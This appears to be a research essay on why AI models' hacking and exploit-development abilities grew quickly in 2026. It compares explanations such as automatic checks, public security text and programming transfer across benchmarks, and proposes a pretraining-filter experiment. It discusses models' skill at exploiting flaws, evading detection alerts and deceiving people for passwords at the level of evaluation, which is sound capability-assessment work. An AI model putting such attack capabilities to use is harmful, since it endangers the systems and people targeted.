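| | Cost per run | Hit rate | Share confirmed | Cost per flaw without checking | Cost per flaw with checking |
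|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | $0.10 | 2% | 5% | $100 | $1,100 |
| Expensive model | $10 | 4% | 90% | $278 | $333 |

The cheap model is the better choice if only computing costs count, but a much worse one once the cost of having people read its reports is included. Fort writes that a thousand adequate detectives will find more bugs than one brilliant one. That may well be true, but someone has to check every bug they claim to find.

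Several published tests meet some of these conditions. XBOW, a security company with early access to Mythos Preview, compared models using the same number of tokens and reported "absolutely unprecedented precision". But token prices differ between models, so the model that performs best with a fixed number of tokens may not perform best on a fixed budget. XBOW also said that GPT-5.5 is much cheaper and probably the better choice for most uses.

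The AI Cyber Challenge did give each team a fixed budget for language models and computing, according to Trail of Bits (2025), which came second. DARPA knew how many flaws there were because it had planted them, and teams found 54 of 63 in the final. But the teams chose their own models and built their own software, so the contest compared whole systems. The rise from 37% of planted flaws found in the semifinal to 86% in the final also doesn't measure how much the models improved, because the finalists had at least ten times as many model credits and another year to work on their systems.

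Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test uses the same targets for each model but doesn't hold spending equal. In a note, Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the closest thing to a discovery benchmark that is still hard enough, citing scores of 61.5% for Opus 4.8 and 76.7% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8's corrected score is 38.5%, which means Mythos Preview succeeded on about twice as many targets. Mythos Preview is also more expensive, so its lead per dollar is smaller. Epoch AI doubts that there was a leap in discovery on a fixed budget, because Glasswing probably brought a surge in spending and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The corrected score doesn't resolve either point, but it makes a real improvement in discovery more likely.

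### From findings to better models

The best-documented case of bug finding that led to a better model involves an older programme, Google's OSS-Fuzz. The vulnerability-reproduction tasks that improved Xiaomi's small model drew on crashes that OSS-Fuzz had already confirmed. Defenders had therefore paid for a supply of flaws that came with the proof RLVR needs.

The newer programmes produce similar material. DARPA promised to release the challenges and data from its contest. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which have shown developers where their models fall short in exploit development. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the company's scanning service, which lets maintainers send feedback on the findings. Training on curl's 45 verdicts, for example, could teach a model to distinguish bugs from vulnerabilities. But there is no public evidence that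 Anthropic trains on them, and the company says it gave Opus 5 no deliberate security training.

OpenAI reports that it built lessons from its own and its customers' use of its models into the Codex Security plugin. This improves the software around the model, which can raise the number of useful findings even if the model stays the same.

The possible supply of training material is large. Anthropic's 6,009 confirmed flaws are about four times as many as CyberGym contains. AI companies usually pay $200 to $2,000 for a training task, so 6,009 tasks would cost $1.2 million to $12 million. Someone would still have to turn each flaw into a working environment, but much of the expensive work of finding the flaws and confirming that they are real is already done.

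The timing rules out most of this money as a cause of the spring jump. Glasswing gave out credits for a model that already existed, and Anthropic started it because of what that model could do. OpenAI's $10 million came only two months earlier. The AI Cyber Challenge was early enough to contribute, but its final had 63 planted flaws, far too few to explain much of the jump by themselves. Glasswing also couldn't have paid for training, as sales of Claude Code may have done, because giving away credits costs Anthropic money.

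Extra searching can't explain the jump in exploit development either. On ExploitGym, every model gets a description of the flaw and the same two hours to exploit it, so a defender's search budget has no effect on the score.

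## Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

The ExploitGym results count against defenders' spending as the main cause, but several explanations fit much of the other evidence equally well. For example, a new model could beat its predecessor at CTF challenges because of automatic checks, public write-ups or better programming.

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should change one's mind about two explanations, A and B:

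odds of A over B afterwards = odds of A over B before × P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)

P(observation | A) is the probability of the observation if A is the main cause. Suppose a rise in CTF scores is 90% likely under either explanation. The fraction is then 1 and the odds stay the same, however steep the rise. But if another observation is 80% likely under A and 20% likely under B, the fraction is 4. Someone who began with even odds should then think A is four times as likely as B.

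Nobody can calculate such probabilities exactly for the causes of AI progress. It still helps to write down what each explanation implies before looking at the results, because people can make almost any explanation fit a result they already know.

### What each explanation implies

The table treats each explanation as if it were the only important cause. "Demand" means the general idea that more money leads to more progress, and "defenders' spending" means only that people search more.

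| Main cause | Checkable field that earns little | Lucrative field that is hard to check | Security tasks without an automatic check | Model trained without security text | Bug search on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Fast progress | Slow progress | Slower progress than on tasks with a check | Learns to hack from rewards, after a slow start | Newer models find more |
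| Public code and vulnerability reports | Depends on how much text the field has | Depends on how much text the field has | Progress wherever there is enough text | Hacks badly | Newer models find more if they learned more from text |
| Skills from programming | Fast only if the work resembles programming | Slow unless the work resembles programming | Progress only on tasks that resemble programming | Hacks almost as well as before | Newer models find more if they program better |
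| Demand | Slow progress | Fast progress | As fast as on other tasks that customers value equally | No clear prediction | Newer models find more |
| Defenders' spending | No prediction | No prediction | No gain in skill | No clear prediction | No improvement |

An observation can separate explanations only if they predict different results. In the last column, for example, four of the five explanations allow for improvement, so an improvement would count against the defenders' spending explanation but would do little to separate the other four.

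That column already has a partial result. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for hacking comes from tests that gave every model the same token limit, so larger budgets can't have produced that growth, though AISI's suite is not a bug search. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* also quotes the figure.

### Progress in other fields

#### Mathematics and freelance work

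Mathematical proof is a good example of a checkable field that earns little. A program can confirm every step of a proof written in a formal language, but few customers pay for the result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

This is some evidence against the demand explanation, though companies may also value mathematics as training in general reasoning. It does less to distinguish between the other explanations, because mathematicians have published an enormous amount of text and writing a formal proof is a lot like programming.

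Freelance work is closer to the opposite case. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, including product designs, buildings, games and data analyses. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A model gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as readily as the professional's. The team first tried detailed scoring lists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

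The best model succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. If verifiability alone explained the growth in cyber capability, this rise should have been much slower.

Anthropic's results also allow a comparison within a single upgrade, from version 5.1 to version 5.2. The last column again uses the log-odds scale.

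| Test | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% | 1.17 |
| CVE Rediscovery | 78.3% | 89.6% | 0.87 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 0.70 |
| CyScenarioBench | 61.7% | 76.3% | 0.69 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 0.59 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (office work, scored against a list of criteria) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 0.20 |

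The freelance projects, which only people can judge, show the largest gain of the six. Office work shows the smallest, though it is also lucrative and hard to check. So neither "checkable fields improve fastest" nor "lucrative fields improve fastest" describes this upgrade well.

A better ability to interpret images could explain part of the freelance result. Many of the projects involve images, video or three-dimensional models, and the score on a chart-reading test rose from 44.8% to 73.4% between the same two versions. A program can check whether a model has read a chart correctly. Training on an easily checked skill could therefore have helped the model do work that is hard to check, although Anthropic doesn't say that this happened.

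The July tests also gave newer models stronger agent software than the original tests had used, according to the announcement reprinted in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The stronger software may account for some of the rise from 2.5% to 16.1%.

#### Time horizons in different fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to existing benchmarks in several fields. For software, science questions and mathematics contests, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. AISI's doubling time for hacking, 4.7 months, is well within that range. Hacking therefore seems to have improved about as fast as these fields, so its lead is over other fields.

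Self-driving is one of those slower fields. METR estimates a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's system, although the market for a reliable self-driving car would be huge. This favours verifiability over demand, since a company can't cheaply run thousands of attempts on real roads. But driving also differs from hacking in ways unrelated to verifiability. A car has to react at once, and one crash in a hundred trips would be unacceptable, whereas a hacker can fail 99 times and still get in.

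The pattern was different for using a computer through its screen, where horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software but grew at a similar rate. The creators of OSWorld, a benchmark for such work, traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A lack of automatic scoring was not what held models back there. The delay did not last, and by November 2026 Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of a later version of OSWorld.

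METR's comparison is mostly between checkable fields, because nearly all benchmark tasks are easy to score. Wei's evidence for his law has the same weakness. So do attempts to measure real-world ability, because, as METR (2026) later pointed out, anything a program can grade can become a training environment.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new tests of AI ability, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their progress on more checkable tasks stayed exponential.

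That result fits the view that automatic checks drive progress, but a single measurement doesn't show how fast models are improving. They could be getting better quickly at designing tests even though they haven't produced a useful one yet, just as they once improved at hacking while failing every hard challenge. If the same staff still reject every design after the software horizon has doubled several more times, the case for verifiability will be much stronger.

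*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some contrary evidence. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. AI mostly improved gradually and across the board, which fits general progress better than a series of separately trained skills. If training on checkable tasks taught only narrow skills, ability should have jumped on some tasks and stood still on others, but the study found little of this.

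#### Why difficulty confuses the comparison

Even perfectly accurate task times would not make progress in two fields comparable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found a bend for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so a field passing through that range would appear to progress faster than a field outside it with the same underlying improvement.

Errors in the human completion times affect estimates of how fast time horizons grow less than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The difference between a two-hour horizon in one field and a four-hour horizon in another may therefore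 be due only to such an error. The 40-fold gap between computer use and software is too large to explain this way.

A job's price is no substitute for the time it takes as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relation between a job's price range and the success rate of OpenAI's model o1. A change in scoring can also look like a change in ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Comparing a field scored by programs with one scored by people therefore mixes differences in the work with differences in how strictly it is scored.

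### Security tasks with and without a check

Comparing tasks within security avoids some of these problems, since the same models attempt the tasks in the same year, often with the same tools.

| Task | Can a program check success? | Is there much public text? | Does it resemble programming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing an exploit | Yes | Little, but detailed | Partly |
| Avoiding detection | Only against automatic alarms | Some | Hardly |
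| Deceiving a person, for example to obtain a password | Not reliably | A great deal | No |

If verifiability is the main cause, models should improve fastest at exploit development. If public text is the main cause, they should improve at least as fast at deception as at exploit development, because public text includes a lot of writing about swindlers and many examples of fraudulent messages. Progress in avoiding detection is less useful for separating verifiability from programming skill, since both explanations imply that it should be slow.

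Published scores, which mostly measure exploitation and reaching a goal inside a network, don't yet permit this comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, notes that The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alerts. There seems to be no public series of scores showing how well several generations of models deceive people.

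CyScenarioBench comes closest, because its networks include monitoring and simulated employees. The change in score from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 on this benchmark can be compared with the change on two exploitation tests, if Anthropic used the same challenges for both models.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 88.4% | 98.0% | 1.86 |
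| ExploitBench, full exploits | 32.2% | 54.1% | 0.91 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 47.0% | 61.7% | 0.60 |

Exploitation improved more, as we would expect if verifiability explains the growth. But the challenges in CyScenarioBench are also longer and few in number, and the score doesn't distinguish a model that the monitoring caught from one that got lost. The Firefox figure is near 100%, where it is very sensitive to a handful of failures.

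A better test would run attacks on one simulated network and score each in two ways. A program would record whether the model reached its goal, and human defenders, who didn't know when an attack would come, would record whether they noticed it. Testers would repeat this with several generations of models. A study of deception would need volunteers who had agreed to take part and couldn't lose anything real. Human judges make both studies slow and expensive, which is probably one reason such scores are missing.

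### The decisive experiment

Comparisons between existing models and fields can never hold everything else equal. An experiment could, by switching two possible causes on and off separately.

1. The researchers prepare two collections of pretraining text. One contains security material such as vulnerability reports, exploits and CTF write-ups. In the other, they replace that material with the same amount of unrelated text.
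2. They pretrain one model on each collection, with the same design and computing budget.
3. They copy each model and give both copies the same training in programming. One copy also practises on security tasks with automatic rewards, while the other spends the same computing power on additional tasks unrelated to security.
4. They test all four models on the same new security tasks, with the same limits on tokens and time.

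The following success rates are invented to show how the results would work.

| | No security rewards | Security rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Security text filtered out | 10% | 25% |
| Security text kept | 20% | 55% |

With neither cause, the model solves 10% of the tasks, presumably through programming and general reasoning. Rewards alone add 15 percentage points and text alone adds 10. If the two simply added up, the model with both would score 35%. It scores 55%, and the remaining 20 points are the *interaction*:

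interaction = 55 − 25 − 20 + 10 = 20

These 20 points appear only when the model has both read about security and practised it, so neither cause alone explains them. We would expect this if reading helps the model get its first successes, which rewards then build on.

The interaction also explains how two people could draw opposite conclusions from the same data. If one adds the text first, the rewards then raise the score from 20% to 55%, which is 35 of the total 45 points, or more than three-quarters of the improvement. If the other adds the rewards first, the rewards contribute only 15 points, or a third. More data would not settle which share is the right one.

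The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, the two separate effects would combine to give about 43% instead of 35%, leaving 12 points unexplained rather than 20. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

Other results would point to other explanations.

- If the model with neither text nor rewards scored nearly as well as the rest, most of the skill would come from programming or general reasoning.
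- If rewards did as much for the filtered model as for the unfiltered one, public text would matter less than it seems.
- If text raised the score greatly and rewards hardly changed it, verifiable security tasks would not be a main cause. Tests on ordinary software still could be, because all four models would have trained on them.

The test would need many tasks, because with 100 independent tasks per model, chance alone could move the interaction by about 16 points either way. With 400 tasks, it could move it by about 8. Two models trained with identical settings can also end up with different abilities, so the researchers would have to repeat at least some of the training runs. Adding a third switch, for training in programming, would test transfer directly but require eight models instead of four.

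This experiment does not vary commercial demand or defenders' budgets. These affect how much training and searching people pay for, so the experiment could show which training works but not why companies bought it.

### What filtering studies in biology have shown

Researchers have removed biology and medicine from models' training text, mainly to see whether this makes the models safer.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about potentially dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models saw some of the remaining text twice, so that all models trained on the same amount. On questions shown without answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance,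 and they showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

These models could still answer many questions when given a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a model with internet access in a security experiment could look up what the researchers had removed, so they would have to run the tests offline or report results with and without reference material.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and passages within them. Removing whole documents left the largest model as good at predicting medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Removing only the medical words and passages left it only as good as one trained with less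 than a 7,000th.

The choice of filter could therefore decide the outcome of a security experiment. For example, a file of map-drawing code may contain one comment that explains a vulnerability. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the comment or remove the useful code along with it. The strictest version would also remove patches that fix vulnerabilities, but then the model would have less code to learn programming from. The researchers should test all four models on ordinary programming to see whether the filtering has made them worse at it.

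Rathi and Radford also found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, so an experiment on small models might underestimate how much of a frontier model's capability comes from the text it was trained on.

Models trained on proteins instead of text show similar results. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models usually predict the effects of mutations better. With the viral proteins removed, increasing model size from the smallest to the largest produced only 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins (uncertainty range 13% to 60%), compared with 99% on other proteins.

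Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost ability, at a cost of $47 to $79 in computing time for the largest model. This weakens the case for filtering as a safeguard. It also suggests that the experiment could be compromised if the filtered model first imitated a stronger one that had read about hacking, because a small number of transcripts could restore much of what the filter took out. The filtered model would have to get its first successes from easier tasks or rewards for partial progress.

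How well these precedents apply to hacking is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, and less well on general tendencies such as rudeness. Knowledge of a particular exploit is precise, but a model could learn the general habit of asking what happens if a user types 12 from ordinary code that checks its inputs. Beam retained some hacking ability even though its developers tried to filter out attack material, which is consistent with this explanation.

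### Who could run it

An outside group can easily do half of the experiment with an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Researchers could train one copy with security rewards and give another copy the same amount of different training. The other half, filtering the pretraining data, requires pretraining a model from scratch because researchers can't undo a downloaded model's training on unfiltered text.

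In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February. On longer attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the longer-attack comparison less weight because it covers few cyber ranges, and cautions that the gap does not show how soon open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

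Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that same month, shows where an experiment on open models would run into difficulty.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws out of 41 with full control | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

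Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, so researchers could see its ability at network attacks rise or fall. But if all four versions of such a model scored zero on full exploits, the experiment would show nothing about the jump of spring 2026. The researchers would need to use the graded steps of ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 had many partial successes.

Testing is affordable. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. Pretraining is more expensive, but O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI and the government body AISI, showed that such organisations can do it for models with about seven billion parameters. However, models of that size can barely do beginner exercises without security training, and they seem to transfer little from one skill to another. Even a clear result from them might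 not hold for a model a hundred times larger.

The frontier companies have the computing power, data and environments to run a better version of the experiment. They could use models of several sizes, all somewhat smaller than their best ones, to see whether the interaction grows with model size. This would deliberately create models that are good at attacks, which is a reason to keep them off public networks and never release them. An institute such as AISI could set the tests and the method of analysis in advance, so that the company doesn't evaluate its own work.

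### What laboratories would have to disclose

A good deal could be learned without any new training, if companies described the models they already have. General denials of deliberate security training leave too much open. The most useful facts would be these:

- **Security tasks in post-training.** How many there were, what each one rewarded, and what share of the computing power they used. For models said to have none, how the company decided what counts as a security task.
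- **Programming tasks that overlap with security.** How many involved repairing crashes or memory errors under another name.
- **Filtering of pretraining text.** O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mention filtering harmful material, but that none says precisely what it removed, how, how much, or how well it worked.
- **Training data from other models.** Which models produced it, whether they had practised attacks, and whether anyone removed attack transcripts.
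- **Scores during development.** Results on the same security and programming tests after pretraining and after each later stage.
- **Search effort behind bug counts.** The number of runs, their cost, and the hours people spent checking the results.

Companies save versions of a model as they train it, and testing those versions would probably give the most information for the least work. Transfer would become much more believable if ExploitBench scores rose sharply while the model was training only on ordinary programming, as would deliberate training if scores stayed flat until security tasks began. A company that considers the details too sensitive to publish could show them to an independent evaluator, who would report only which stage produced the gain.
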